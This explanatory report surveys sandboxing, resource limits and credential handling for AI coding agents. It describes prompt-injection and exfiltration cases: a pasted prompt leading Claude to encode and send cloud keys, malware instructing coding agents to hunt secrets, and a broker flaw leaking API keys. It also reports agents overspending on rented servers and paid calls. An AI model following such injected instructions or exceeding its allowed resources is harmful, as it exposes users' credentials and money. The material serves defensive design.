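A virtual machine runs its own kernel on simulated hardware. If Ana's script tried to open `.bashrc`, this guest kernel would handle the request, and any change would go to a virtual disk, which is often a large file on the host. The code can take over the guest kernel and still have no access to the laptop. To get out, it would have to exploit a flaw in the virtual machine monitor, the program that simulates the hardware, or in the host's support for virtual machines.

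Simulating less hardware leaves less room for such flaws. Agache, Brooker and colleagues (*Firecracker*, 2020) built the microVM system Firecracker at Amazon Web Services (AWS). It simulates only a network card, a disk and a keyboard whose only button resets the machine. Even so, Andronchik and Lokhmakov found two published flaws in Firecracker and two in Cloud Hypervisor, a similar system. Three of the four could help code cross the boundary, and those three became public in 2026. A third such system, libkrun, had no published flaws, but its developers had no automated testing for them, so it may be that nobody had looked.

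These counts are weak evidence of which system is safest, because a heavily examined program will have more known flaws. How quickly products adopt fixes may matter more. The developers of the underlying systems usually released a fix on the day they announced a flaw, but some sandbox products used versions more than a year old.

Reported start-up times for Firecracker vary with what people measure. AWS reports under 125 milliseconds to start a microVM on one of its servers. *Nanvix* (2026) reports a median of 1,055 milliseconds, but that covers setting up the network, booting Linux, starting a small web server and getting a reply. Starting from a snapshot, a saved copy of a machine that has already booted, reduced this to 69 milliseconds. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) reports that a conventional virtual machine, with a full set of simulated hardware, took about 6.5 seconds to boot.

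### WebAssembly and browsers

A WebAssembly module has no instruction for making a system call. It can only call functions that the program running it provides. If none of these opens files, Ana's script has no way to open `.bashrc`. The module usually runs in the same process as the engine that executes it, so a bug in the engine, or careless code in one of the provided functions, could let the script escape the sandbox.

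Starting a WebAssembly module needs no new kernel and often no new process. But to run Python this way, someone has to compile the interpreter and any packages that contain machine code for WebAssembly. This approach suits a chart-drawing data assistant better than a coding agent, which needs a shell, compilers and whatever else the project uses. In a web browser, the code runs on the user's computer, inside the browser's existing sandbox, so it poses little direct danger to the company's servers.

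The table compares the options. The start-up times come from different machines and measure different things, so only large differences mean much.

| Type of sandbox | Shared with the host | What would break the boundary | Measured start-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating-system rules | Kernel, and usually many files and programs | A kernel flaw or loose rules | About 6 ms to run a trivial command |
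| Container | Kernel | A flaw in the kernel or in the program that sets up the container | About 260 ms to run the same command |
| gVisor | Kernel, through the Sentry's 84 system calls | A flaw in the Sentry, usually with another in the host | 161 ms to a first web reply |
| MicroVM | Hardware and a small monitor | A flaw in the monitor or the host's virtualisation | 1,055 ms to a first web reply, or 69 ms from a snapshot |
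| Full virtual machine | Hardware and a larger monitor | The same, with more simulated hardware to attack | About 6.5 s to boot |
| WebAssembly | Usually the engine's process | A flaw in the engine or in a function it provides | Not timed in these tests |

### Loading packages

Packages can take much longer to load than the sandbox takes to start. In *Readie*, Sivaraman, Li and colleagues (2026) timed the startup of a container that needed three common Python packages and whose image (a packaged file system) was not yet on the machine. The container was ready after 17.4 seconds, 15 of which were spent downloading and unpacking the layer that held the packages.

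Some services avoid the download by keeping one large image with hundreds of packages installed. But Python still has to load a package into memory, which took 1 to 7.3 seconds for each of the three packages. Restoring a snapshot taken after the package had loaded took 0.29 to 0.42 seconds.

A snapshot containing every package would be slow to restore, because restore time grows with the amount of memory saved. Sivaraman and colleagues measured restore time as about 0.32 seconds plus 0.0031 seconds per megabyte, so a 30 MB snapshot takes about 0.4 seconds and a 300 MB one about 1.25 seconds. Preparing the right snapshot for each task is also difficult, because an agent may load new packages after its first step, as happened in 31% of the 6,833 agent sessions they examined.

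Their system keeps a small set of snapshots with different combinations of packages. For each script, it picks the snapshot with the lowest expected total time, including the time to load any missing packages. It then runs the script in a fresh container, which it destroys afterwards. This made start-up 3 to 22 times faster than existing methods that used the same amount of storage. Faster start-up also improves security indirectly by removing much of the incentive to reuse an old sandbox.

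### A safe workspace

Even a virtual machine gives little protection if it can write to Ana's whole home directory. NVIDIA's guidance is mostly about what people put inside the sandbox, which matters more than the strength of its boundary.

NVIDIA treats blocking writes outside the project folder as mandatory. This would stop the change to `.bashrc` and to other files that the computer later runs or relies on. The check has to follow symbolic links, which are files that point to other files, before testing whether a path is inside the project. Otherwise, writing to a link in the project could change a file outside it.

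Some files inside the project also need protection. Many agents read their settings from the project folder, including hooks, which are commands the harness runs automatically at certain moments. Hooks often run outside the sandbox, so a script that can edit one may be able to run code without restrictions. NVIDIA recommends allowing only the user to change such files, by hand, and blocking all other edits even if the user approves them.

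Products differ more in which files they let sandboxed code read. Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, part of the Claude Code manual, says that sandboxed commands can by default read the whole computer except for blocked folders. Users can block the home directory and then allow the project folder. NVIDIA recommends blocking any read outside the project unless the task needs it. Anthropic's default breaks fewer tools, because many read settings from outside the project, but it relies heavily on the network controls to keep private files from leaving the machine.

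NVIDIA also wants users to approve an exception each time it is needed, because an approval that was reasonable once may help an attacker later. This is sound in principle, but users already approve nearly every prompt they see, so rules that make exceptions rare are probably more useful than extra prompts.

Finally, sandboxes have to be destroyed, because old ones accumulate passwords, private code and downloaded programs that an attacker could use. NVIDIA suggests creating a new environment for each task or replacing it on a regular schedule, such as rebuilding a virtual machine every week. Podala Narasimha (2026), in *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, recommends one sandbox per session, because reusing one for several people could carry harmful material from one session to the next. The paper also recommends starting a pool of sandboxes in advance to avoid delays.

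Each session of the sales assistant gets a new sandbox that contains the manager's spreadsheet, which the code can only read, and an empty folder for the table and chart. The code can't open other people's uploads because they aren't in the sandbox. After the manager has fetched the results, the service deletes everything in the sandbox, including any malicious package the assistant installed. A coding agent's project has to remain after the session, however, so anything harmful the agent wrote there also remains.

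### Undoing changes

A sandbox can also let code change files without making the changes permanent right away. Sandlock does this with copy-on-write. When a script changes a file, the sandbox leaves the original alone and stores the new version separately, and the script then reads the new version in place of the original. At the end, the user or harness can apply the changes, discard them or set them aside for inspection.

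*Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (Yan, 2025) describes a prototype that automatically decides how to handle each command. It runs read-only commands directly and blocks commands on a denylist. For any other command, it borrows the idea of a transaction from databases: it copies the project folder before running the command and restores the copy if the command reports failure.

The sandbox worked every time in Yan's tests, but these covered only ten scenarios in one 250 MB project, with a 26-million-parameter model that is tiny by current standards. Yan puts the extra time at 14.5%, but the reported averages for installing a package, 4.69 seconds without the sandbox and 6.51 with it, imply about 39%. Most of the extra time went on copying the project folder, so a larger project would take longer.

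The biggest limitation is that Yan's prototype restores the old copy only when a command reports failure. Most of the accidents in the first section involved commands that ran exactly as instructed. A command that deletes the wrong folder reports success, so the prototype would keep the deletion. Caper's approach of examining what changed seems much better, though it is slower and depends on a model's judgement. A simpler alternative is to keep the old copy for a few days so that a person who notices the damage can restore it.

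A snapshot of local files cannot undo an action on another computer, such as the deletion at PocketOS, so backups need to be kept where the code cannot reach them. Yan suggests reversing remote actions with a second request, such as one to shut down a server the agent started, though not every action can be reversed. Wang and Zheng suggest holding back web requests until someone accepts the script's results. This would work for a notification at the end of a script, but scripts that need to query a database would have the same problem as under Caper's network ban.

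### Anthropic's three designs

Anthropic uses a different kind of sandbox in each of its three main agent products. When Claude writes and runs code in the claude.ai chat application, the code runs in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers, with a file system that lasts for one session. The code cannot access the user's computer, so the main risk is to Anthropic's systems and to other customers. The drawback is that Claude has no lasting workspace and cannot use the files on the user's machine.

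Claude Code does need those files, and Anthropic assumes that its users are programmers who can read shell commands. Claude Code first relied on approval prompts and later added an operating-system sandbox, which uses Seatbelt on Macs and bubblewrap on Linux. Commands may write only in the project folder, and they have no network access unless the user allows it. Within those limits, they can run without approval. According to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), this reduced permission prompts by 84% in the company's internal use. That figure measures convenience, not how many attacks the sandbox stopped, but fewer prompts probably also help security because people pay more attention to each one.

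The Claude Code sandbox has gaps that users may not expect. It covers shell commands and the programs they start, but Claude's built-in tools for reading and editing files follow the permission rules instead. If a command fails because of the sandbox, Claude can ask to run it outside. If the sandbox cannot start, perhaps because bubblewrap is missing, Claude Code displays a warning and runs commands unsandboxed. Administrators can turn off these last two behaviours, and a company that relies on the sandbox should do so.

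Claude Cowork does office tasks for people who may not understand shell commands. Asking them to approve one would be pointless, so Anthropic runs the code in a full virtual machine. The machine can access only the folder the user chose and Claude's own settings folder. Users can make a folder read-only, or let Claude change files in it but not delete them.

At first, the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, and no program outside could grant it an exception. But whenever the machine failed to start, Cowork stopped working and Claude could not help fix the problem. Anthropic therefore moved the agent's loop outside and left only the code execution inside, which it says had little effect on security. It also moved out the local tool servers, add-on programs that give the agent extra abilities. Some needed to work with other software on the computer, and updates to the virtual machine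 kept breaking them. Users now have to trust these add-ons as they would any other program they install.

The virtual machine also keeps out a company's security software. Many companies install endpoint detection tools, which monitor each computer's files and processes for signs of an attack. These tools detect Cowork's virtual machine as a single process and cannot inspect the activity inside it. Anthropic lets administrators collect logs of that activity, but acknowledges that the logs do not replace live monitoring. Claude Code's sandbox avoids most of this problem because its commands run as ordinary processes on the host. A company with good monitoring might therefore reasonably prefer the sandbox, despite its weaker boundary, at least for code that it does not expect to be malicious.

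### What other agents use

Codex takes a similar approach to Claude Code. OpenAI says Codex uses Seatbelt on Macs, bubblewrap on Linux and OpenAI's own sandbox on Windows, and turns the sandbox on automatically in the default permissions mode. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, commands can typically change only the current workspace, and network access is off by default. OpenAI's configuration for its own staff allows Codex to run only in read-only mode or with writing confined to the workspace.

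OpenAI had to build the Windows version because Windows has no close equivalent of Seatbelt. InfoQ (2026) reports that the company considered Windows Sandbox, a disposable virtual machine included in some editions of Windows, but rejected it because Codex needs direct access to the developer's tools and projects. OpenAI's first version instead created a special identity for sandboxed commands and allowed it to write only in chosen folders. Git's records in each project remained protected.

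*SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok Build also rely on the operating system or a language runtime for isolation. Separate products often isolate code more strongly by giving it its own kernel. Of the 22 sandboxes that Prasakis lists, 12 do this, including Docker's sandbox for coding agents and the hosted service E2B.

Many people still use no sandbox. Prasakis surveyed 68 users of coding agents, and only 26 (38%) said they currently used one. The survey was informal and drew on the author's own contacts, a third of whom worked in security, so the share among all users could well be lower. However, some of the Codex users may have had a sandbox without knowing it.

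The 33 people who had used sandboxes most often complained about network connections, having to set up their tools and logins again, and sharing files with the host. But among those who had never used a sandbox, 60% had never considered it, and only a quarter said the benefit did not seem worth the effort. Turning on a basic sandbox by default might therefore protect more people than offering them a stronger one.

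## How are runaway programs stopped?

Sandboxes stop runaway programs by limiting how much of the machine they can use and for how long. No general test can determine beforehand whether a program will finish, but a timer can end any program after 30 seconds without analysing it. A 30-second deadline is a safety property in Schneider's sense, so a monitor can enforce it. However, the timer also stops harmless programs that need more time.

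### What the kernel does at each limit

On Linux, most resource limits rely on control groups, or cgroups, which are sets of processes whose resource use the kernel adds together. A new process joins its parent's group, so a script cannot get a fresh allowance by starting another program. Groups can contain smaller groups, and the Linux kernel documentation's *Control Group v2* explains that nothing inside a group can escape the limits on the groups that contain it. But each limit defaults to "max", which means no limit, so somebody has to set it.

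| Resource | Where the limit is set | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Processor time | `cpu.max` | The kernel pauses the group until its next allowance |
| Memory (soft limit) | `memory.high` | The kernel slows the group down and tries to free memory |
| Memory (hard limit) | `memory.max` | The kernel tries to free memory, then kills a process in the group |
| Number of processes | `pids.max` | The kernel refuses to start another, and the program gets an error |
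| Disk speed | `io.max` | The kernel delays reads and writes |
| Disk space | A quota or a fixed-size disk | Writing fails, or the service shuts the sandbox down |
| Output | The harness | The harness cuts the output off or stores the excess |
| Elapsed time | A timer in the harness | The harness kills the whole group |

The processor limit is an allowance of processor time per period, which is normally 100 milliseconds. A limit of two processors gives the group 200 milliseconds of processor time in each period. Eight busy processes on eight processors would use that up in 25 milliseconds and wait for the other 75, so they would run slowly but not fail.

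Memory is harder to ration because the kernel can't take it back from a program that is using it. The kernel first discards cached copies of files or moves some of the group's memory to disk (swapping). If the group still can't stay within its hard limit, the kernel kills a process, but never one outside the group. Killing one process can leave the rest of a program running in a broken state, so the kernel can be set to kill the whole group. Swapping has a separate limit, and if nobody sets it, a program that leaks memory can keep the disk busy for some time before it is killed.

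Control groups limit how fast a program reads from and writes to disk, but not how much space its files take up. A program that writes 100 MB a second would fill 360 GB in an hour. The sample sandbox in Podala Narasimha's framework therefore limits temporary files to 512 MB, in addition to limiting the program to one processor and 1 GB of memory.

Output needs its own limit because it leaves the sandbox. If a script prints the same line forever, the text accumulates in the harness's memory, which the script's memory limit doesn't cover. Long output is also expensive for a model to process. Microsoft's TokenOps, a system for controlling the cost of agents, stores oversized output elsewhere and gives the model a reference to it.

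The processor limit never ends a program, and a script waiting forever for a reply hardly uses the processor, so the harness needs a timer. When time runs out, the harness must kill the whole group, because the script's child processes could otherwise keep running. The kernel has a single command for this, which also kills processes that are starting at that moment. In the Cloud Security Alliance article *LLMs Writing Code?*, Rempe (2025) gives 30 seconds as an example of a maximum for model-written code.

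### Three runaway programs

Suppose a server with 16 processors and 64 GB of memory runs model-written code in a container limited to 2 processors, 4 GB of memory, 256 processes and 30 seconds. Swapping is off.

The first program is an endless loop, `while True: pass`. It uses only one processor, so it never reaches the processor limit, and the timer kills it after 30 seconds. Other programs on the server still have 15 processors and probably run as usual. If the program ran the loop in 16 processes at once, the processor limit would take effect within the first tenth of a second and leave 14 processors for the other programs.

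The second program leaks memory, meaning it keeps requesting memory and never releases any. If it leaks 500 MB a second, it reaches 4 GB after about 8 seconds and the kernel kills it. If it leaks less than about 133 MB a second, the timer ends it first. Either way, the rest of the server keeps 60 GB. With no limits, the faster leak would use up all 64 GB in about two minutes, and the kernel might then kill somebody else's program to free memory.

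The third program is a fork bomb, which keeps starting copies of itself that do the same. If the number of copies doubles each round, it reaches 256 after eight rounds, probably in well under a second. The kernel then refuses to start any more. According to the documentation, fork bombs usually hit a process limit before a memory limit, and this one would unless each copy needed more than about 16 MB of its own. The 256 copies keep trying to start more until the timer kills them, but they share two processors, so the rest of the server is hardly affected. Without a process limit, the server could run out of process numbers, and an administrator might be unable to start the command to kill the bomb.

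The sales assistant's faulty comparison would behave like a very fast memory leak. A table of 1.6 billion rows needs 12.8 GB even if each row holds a single 8-byte number, so the kernel would kill the script and the server would keep running. The killed script cannot print an error message, so the harness should tell the model that the script ran out of memory. Otherwise the model may run it again.

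### Spending outside the sandbox

A limit on a container does not apply to computers that the program rents elsewhere. *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network* (Cross, 2026) describes an agent whose operator wanted to scan a network run by hobbyists. A server costing $5 to $10 a month could have done this. The agent instead rented five machines from AWS, each with 48 processors, and ran up a $6,531.30 bill in 24 hours, which AWS later reduced to $1,894. Limiting the agent's own code to two processors would not have helped, because it takes only a few small web requests to rent another 240.

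A runaway program can be expensive when it calls paid services. Churchill (2026), in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, describes a case from a report by Google Cloud and the security company Mandiant. A financial company's agent was correcting accounting records when it found a corrupted value. The tool for formatting the record failed, and the agent kept trying to fix the problem. It made more than 15,000 paid calls in under an hour, which cost about $50,000.

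Neither case involved an attacker, but attackers can also run up bills deliberately. OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes lists of common security risks, calls this "denial of wallet". Its *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* covers applications that let people make excessive, uncontrolled use of a model, and recommends quotas, timeouts and limits on the number of requests. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), the risk has since risen from tenth to sixth place on OWASP's list. The new edition also recommends spending caps and limits based on the amount of text a model processes, since one cheap request can now trigger a lot of expensive computing.

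A monthly budget is a poor defence against a runaway agent because billing figures arrive too late. Wiggers reports in *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* that cloud billing lags about a day behind an agent's spending. An alert based on those figures might not have reached the hobbyist until the money had been spent.

TokenOps gives each run (one task from start to finish) its own budget and checks it before every model call. If a run has spent $1.90 of a $2 budget and the next call could cost up to 15 cents, the system lowers the limit on the answer's length or refuses the call. At about 80% of the budget, it switches to a cheaper model and tells the agent to answer from what it already has. Ordinary code makes these decisions, so nothing the agent writes can override them.

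In the first version, two agents working on the same run in separate processes each tracked only its own spending, so together they could spend $4 on a $2 budget. Microsoft fixed this by recording all spending in one shared ledger. By default, each process checks a local copy before a call and updates the ledger afterwards. This is faster, but agents working at the same time may overspend slightly. A strict check avoids this by reading the ledger before each call.

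In Microsoft's 27 trials, average spending was 78.9% lower than with no controls, and the share of runs that finished within the budget rose from 67% to 96%. The test was small, and Microsoft was evaluating its own system. The figures don't measure whether the answers were right, and Microsoft acknowledges that a spending cap can't determine this.

TokenOps only controls spending that passes through it, so it would not stop an agent from renting machines directly. That limit has to be set in the cloud account, for example as a quota on rented processors. Companies also need to monitor total spending across runs. Jacobs reports in *Amazon spent $1.8 million on a failed AI project* that the project went 860% over budget and nobody noticed for five months. If that money went on thousands of ordinary-looking runs, a limit on each run would not have caught the problem.

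### When limits are too low

Low limits reduce the resources a runaway program can use, but they also kill legitimate work. Limits are particularly hard to set for coding agents because their memory use is uneven. *AgentCgroup* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured Claude Code on 144 coding tasks without any limits. The agent itself used about 185 MB, but tests and package installations caused bursts that lasted a second or two. In the most extreme task, which involved medical imaging software, memory use averaged 264 MB and peaked at 4,060 MB, just under the 4 GB limit in the example above.

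A fixed memory limit near the average would have killed that task, while one at the peak would have left more than 90% of the memory idle. This waste matters to a company that runs many agents, because a 128 GB server could hold only 32 to 64 of them if each reserved its peak of 2 to 4 GB, even though the server's processors would be mostly idle.

A limit that is high enough for an agent's first attempt can also be too low for its fifth, because leftovers from earlier attempts could take up as much as 502 MB. In at least 85% of the tasks, the agent ran the same kind of test three or more times in a row. If the agent runs inside the container, exceeding the limit can destroy its record of the work so far. Running the agent's loop outside the container, as Claude Cowork does, avoids that loss.

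Zheng and colleagues propose giving each command its own control group inside the container and letting the agent specify the command's expected memory use. This seems sensible, since an agent can usually distinguish in advance between a small job, such as listing files, and a large one, such as running a big test suite. But an attacker who controls the agent could request too much memory, so the container still needs a hard limit.

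Tight limits also make agents look less capable. In *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026), Anthropic tested a model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that agents solve by typing commands. The benchmark recommends an amount of memory and processor time for each task, and Anthropic ran the same model with six settings, from exactly those amounts to no limit. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limit than with the recommended amounts, which is more than the gap between some of the top models on public rankings.

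At the recommended resource limits, 5.8% of tasks failed because of infrastructure errors, mostly when a brief spike in memory use got the container killed. Tripling the limits cut this to 2.1% but barely changed the success rate, because most of those tasks would have failed anyway. Removing the limits reduced the errors by only another 1.6 points but raised the success rate by almost 4 points. The agent could now use methods that the limits had ruled out, such as installing large packages or running heavy tests. In one statistics task, some models began by installing the usual Python data packages and ran out of memory before writing any code, while others did the mathematics with Python's standard library.

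How much extra memory helps depends on the task. On SWE-bench, which consists of bugs in real projects and needs less memory, Anthropic found that five times as much memory raised scores by only 1.54 points. For Terminal-Bench, Anthropic suggests guaranteeing each task the recommended amount and killing it only when it reaches about three times that. This is a reasonable starting point for everyday agents too, but a team should measure its own builds first. Time limits should also suit the task, since thirty seconds is plenty for most questions about a spreadsheet but too short to compile many large programs.

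### Harm within the limits

Resource limits cap what a runaway program can consume. In the example, each program can use at most 60 seconds of processor time and 4 GB of memory. But the damage a program causes often has little to do with how much it consumes. The deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds and one request. Deleting a folder of family photographs can take less than a second and almost no memory.

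Theft can take even less computing time. The sales assistant's database password is perhaps 20 characters long, and a script can send it to an attacker in a fraction of a second. A shorter deadline would not help, because one short enough to stop the theft would probably also stop the assistant from looking up last quarter's orders.

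## What may the code do in the user's name?

A sandbox does not protect an online account if the code inside it has the account's password. Suppose the sales assistant's script runs in a microVM it cannot escape. If the script's database password also allows changes, the script can still send `DELETE FROM orders`. The deletion happens on the database server, outside the microVM, and the server accepts the command because the password is valid.

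An attacker who copies the password may not need the sandbox again. They can log in from anywhere the database accepts connections, and the password keeps working after the service has destroyed the sandbox. How much harm they can do depends mostly on what the credential allows. (A credential is anything a service accepts as proof of permission, such as a password, an API key or an access token.)

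### Least privilege and the confused deputy

In a 1975 paper on protecting information in computers, Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder wrote that every program and user should have only the "least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". They called this the principle of least privilege and compared it to the military's need-to-know rule. The sales assistant only needs to read orders, so its database account should allow nothing else. The database would then reject the deletion, whether it came from an attacker or a mistake.

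Norm Hardy described a related problem in 1988, in a story he called nearly true. A company that rented out computer time had a compiler that any customer could run. The compiler could write to a system folder because it recorded usage statistics there. The same folder held the company's billing records. Customers could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one gave the name of the billing file. The customer had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the billing records.

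Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy because it used authority it had for one purpose to serve somebody who lacked that authority. His remedy was to have customers give the compiler permission to write to a particular file, instead of just the file's name. The customer had no permission to write to the billing file, so could not have given it to the compiler.

Coding agents are easy to confuse in this way. Suppose a programmer asks an agent to answer bug reports on a public project, and the agent's access token also opens the company's private projects. A stranger without access to those projects could file a report asking the agent to include a private file in its reply, and the agent would be able to open it. Hardy's remedy is hard to apply here because, as with any prompt injection, nothing in the model's input enforces whose authority applies to which instruction.

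### A theft the user asked for

The instructions can also come from the user. In an Anthropic exercise in February 2026, an employee pasted in a researcher's prompt, and Claude sent out the employee's cloud keys. The prompt told Claude to read `~/.aws/credentials`, the file where Amazon's cloud tools usually keep access keys, and to encode the contents before sending them. Claude complied in nearly every run, but every run used the same prompt, so the result doesn't show how often such tricks work.

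Anthropic explains that its model-based defences compare the agent's actions with what the user wants. In a typical prompt injection, the user asks for a summary of a web page and the agent starts uploading keys, which is a mismatch the defences can detect. Here the employee had asked for the upload, so the action matched the request.

Anthropic adds that a human contractor given the same script would have done the same. That seems a little generous, since a careful contractor might have asked why setting up a program involved sending keys to a stranger's server. A check could also forbid uploading credentials no matter who asks, but it would have to recognise the credentials after the script had encoded them.

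A file boundary that kept the `.aws` folder out of reach, or network controls that blocked the upload, would have stopped the theft regardless of anyone's intentions. Claude Code's sandbox leaves that folder readable by default, so it would have had to rely on the network controls.

The prompt remained dangerous after the exercise. Anthropic staff shared it on Slack to discuss it, and someone pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack. The company then added a distinctive string to the thread to notice if any agent picked up the prompt.

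### Giving the code less to steal

The easiest improvement is to remove secrets that the code inherits but does not need. On Linux, `env -i python3 report.py` starts a script with none of the parent program's environment variables. But a program can often read the variables of other programs running under the same account, and many tools keep their keys in files, so the sandbox must also hide outside processes and give the code an empty home folder.

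Attackers look for these leftovers. In August 2025, some published malicious packages on npm, the main registry for JavaScript. According to Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories*, a script in the packages searched for password files, login keys and cryptocurrency wallets. It also checked whether the victim had a coding agent installed and, if so, told the agent to search.

The credentials that remain should cover as little as possible. The sales assistant's database administrator could set up its access like this:

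```sql
CREATE VIEW product_orders AS
  SELECT product, order_date, amount FROM orders;
GRANT SELECT ON product_orders TO sales_assistant;
```

A view is a saved query that behaves like a table. The assistant's account can read three columns through the view, but it can't change anything or read the customers' identities. An attacker who took over the script could still steal the sales figures. If the flawed page on the internal sales site used this account, a visitor who altered its database command could read only those three columns.

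An experiment with decoys suggests that narrow credentials also attract less misuse. Help Net Security's *Bots exploited leaked AWS key from Docker image in under 8 seconds* (2026) reports that Billy Tsouvalas and Nick Nikiforakis of Stony Brook University hid working keys for AWS, OpenAI and Anthropic in 300 container images and published them. Attackers drained the balances behind the OpenAI and Anthropic keys, but never ran a model with the keys that had restricted permissions. The researchers think the attackers' scanners check what each key allows.

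Making credentials expire gives limited protection against a fast attacker. In the first round of the experiment, attackers used more than half of the AWS keys within a minute of publication and all of them within 15 minutes. Even temporary AWS credentials that last only 15 minutes would still have been valid when attackers first used them.

Expiry is much more useful against later misuse. Many attackers only checked whether an AWS key worked, and the OpenAI keys went unused for weeks after a few early tests. About a month after the last image went up, somebody sent 143 requests with a single key in under a day and emptied the account. The researchers suspect the keys had been resold. A key that expired after one day would have stopped working by then.

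Another safeguard, a standard called DPoP, ties a token to a cryptographic key that its rightful holder keeps, so a copy of the token is useless without the key. @IT's *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿* describes DPoP in a summary of advice from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which also warns against long-lived keys and against leaving keys in settings files and logs. DPoP offers little protection if the token and the key are both in the sandbox, because malicious code can copy both.

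### A git push through a broker

The most thorough option is to keep the secret outside the sandbox, in a service called a credential broker. The code sends the broker a request without the secret, and the broker checks it against set rules, adds the secret and forwards the request.

Claude Code on the web, which runs each session in a sandbox on a remote server, has a broker for Git. Suppose Ana asks it to fix a login bug and to put the result on a branch, a separate line of changes, called `fix-login`. As Anthropic describes the system, the push that uploads Claude's work to GitHub goes through these steps:

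1. Claude runs `git push origin fix-login` in the sandbox. Git connects to Anthropic's proxy and presents a limited credential that Anthropic created for this purpose.
2. The proxy verifies the credential.
3. The proxy checks that the push is going to the right repository (the project's store of code) and to the branch configured for the session.
4. The proxy attaches the real access token and forwards the push to GitHub.

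A malicious package in the sandbox could copy the limited credential, but GitHub would not accept it. If a prompt injection caused Claude to try to push to the main branch or to an attacker's repository, the proxy would block the push. The proxy would not stop Claude from pushing harmful code to `fix-login`, so somebody still has to review that branch before merging it. Amplifying found that projects often skip this review.

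Claude Cowork keeps the user's own credentials in the host computer's password store (the keychain) and gives each session a token with reduced permissions to use inside the virtual machine. Anthropic can revoke this token without affecting the user's own credentials. Session tokens are simpler than the Git proxy because they don't require a program that understands each kind of request. But the service that accepts the token has to enforce its limits, and many services offer only broad permissions.

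A broker can prevent code from copying a secret but still let the code misuse it. Many programmers log in to GitHub with an SSH key, and Docker's sandbox for coding agents lets code inside it request logins with a key that stays on the host. @IT's *人が「承認」した無害なコマンドでAIが乗っ取られる コードエディタCursorを襲った“2行の攻撃”*, which summarises a Docker blog post, points out that malicious code can't copy the key but can use it for as long as the sandbox runs.

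How much the code can do with a borrowed secret depends on which requests the broker accepts. A broker for the sales assistant could forward any database command the script writes, which would let the script read everything the account can read. Or it could offer a single function, such as `sales_by_product(quarter)`, and return only totals. The second design is much safer, but the assistant couldn't answer a manager who asked for sales by week. A reasonable compromise is to offer fixed functions for sensitive data and let the script write its own queries for the rest.

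### When the broker fails

Docker's sandbox has a broker for API keys. A developer stores the keys on the host, the agent sends requests with a placeholder, and a proxy outside the microVM replaces the placeholder with the real key. Developers can also download a kit, a packaged agent configuration that names which domains should receive each key. Version 0.43.0, released in September 2026, began recording which domains the developer had approved.

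The proxy never checked that record. According to The Hacker News' *Docker Sandboxes Flaw Lets Malicious AI Agent Kit Updates Steal Developers' API* (2026), it checked only whether an approval existed for the service, such as Anthropic, and then sent the key to whatever domains the current version of the kit named. A developer could therefore approve a harmless kit once, and a later update could send the developer's real key to an attacker. Peyton Kennedy, a researcher at the security company Endor Labs, discovered the flaw and described it in the company's *CVE-2026-136998*.

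Kennedy tested this with a dummy key. He approved a kit that listed only Anthropic's address, then replaced it with a version that listed his own test server. When he next created a sandbox, no prompt appeared, and the proxy sent the dummy key to his server. The approval still applied after the original sandbox was deleted. The log showed an allowed connection but contained no mention of the key, so a developer who checked it would have found nothing unusual.

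The proxy had the same flaw as Hardy's compiler. It had the authority to use the key, but somebody without that authority could choose where the key went. The flaw also fits Rashidi's pattern of systems that check a permission only once.

Docker fixed the flaw on 30 November 2026 in version 0.55.0, which PCQuest says enforces the approved destinations. Nobody has reported an attack that used the flaw. On a ten-point severity scale, Kennedy scored it 6.9 and Docker 5.6. They disagreed on whether harm to the account behind a stolen key should count, though that account is surely what matters to most developers. The damage could have been wide, because Docker by default shares a stored key among all the sandboxes on a machine, and a typical developer's GitHub token can be used to change all of their repositories.

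Other brokers have had simpler bugs. stack.watch's *Docker Sandboxes* lists one from October 2026 in the code that hid login tokens from the sandbox. Its check for a provider's address was case-sensitive, but domain names are not. Sandboxed code could request `Login.example.com` instead of `login.example.com`, reach the same server and, if the user completed the login, receive the real tokens.

Daytona (2026), another sandbox provider, found that its proxy had been passing a credential into the sandbox with incoming requests. Code that stole it gained all the permissions of the account that had launched the sandbox, including access to the organisation's other sandboxes. Daytona fixed this within five hours of the report.

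Brokers seem prone to such bugs because companies usually write their own. Anthropic says established isolation tools such as gVisor have held up in its products, while its custom proxy failed. Even a flawed broker is better than putting the key in the sandbox, where any script could read it without exploiting a bug. But it still makes sense to give the broker short-lived keys with narrow permissions, in case it fails.

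### Whose identity the agent uses

An agent can log in as its user or have its own identity. If Ana's agent logs in as Ana, it can open whatever she can and nothing more, and her company has no extra accounts to manage. But the agent's actions then appear in the logs as Ana's, and the company may have to lock her out to stop the agent. Daytona noted that the use of a stolen credential would have looked like ordinary activity in its logs, because the credential belonged to a real account.

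A separate identity makes the agent's actions easy to trace and the agent easy to switch off, but it can create another confused deputy. Suppose a company's assistant serves every department and its account can read all their files. A junior employee who isn't allowed to open the salary file asks the assistant what the directors earn. The file server returns the file because it checks the assistant's permissions, not the employee's.

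The company could avoid this by checking both identities and allowing only what both may do. If a manager may read and edit all orders, and the sales assistant may only read them, the assistant can read all orders for the manager but edit none. For a trainee who may see only orders from the northern region, it could read only those. OAuth 2.0, the usual standard for letting one application act for a user in another, has an extension for tokens that name both the user and the program acting for them.

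Checking both identities would not have prevented the theft in Anthropic's exercise. The employee was entitled to read the access keys and had told Claude to read them, so both checks would have passed.

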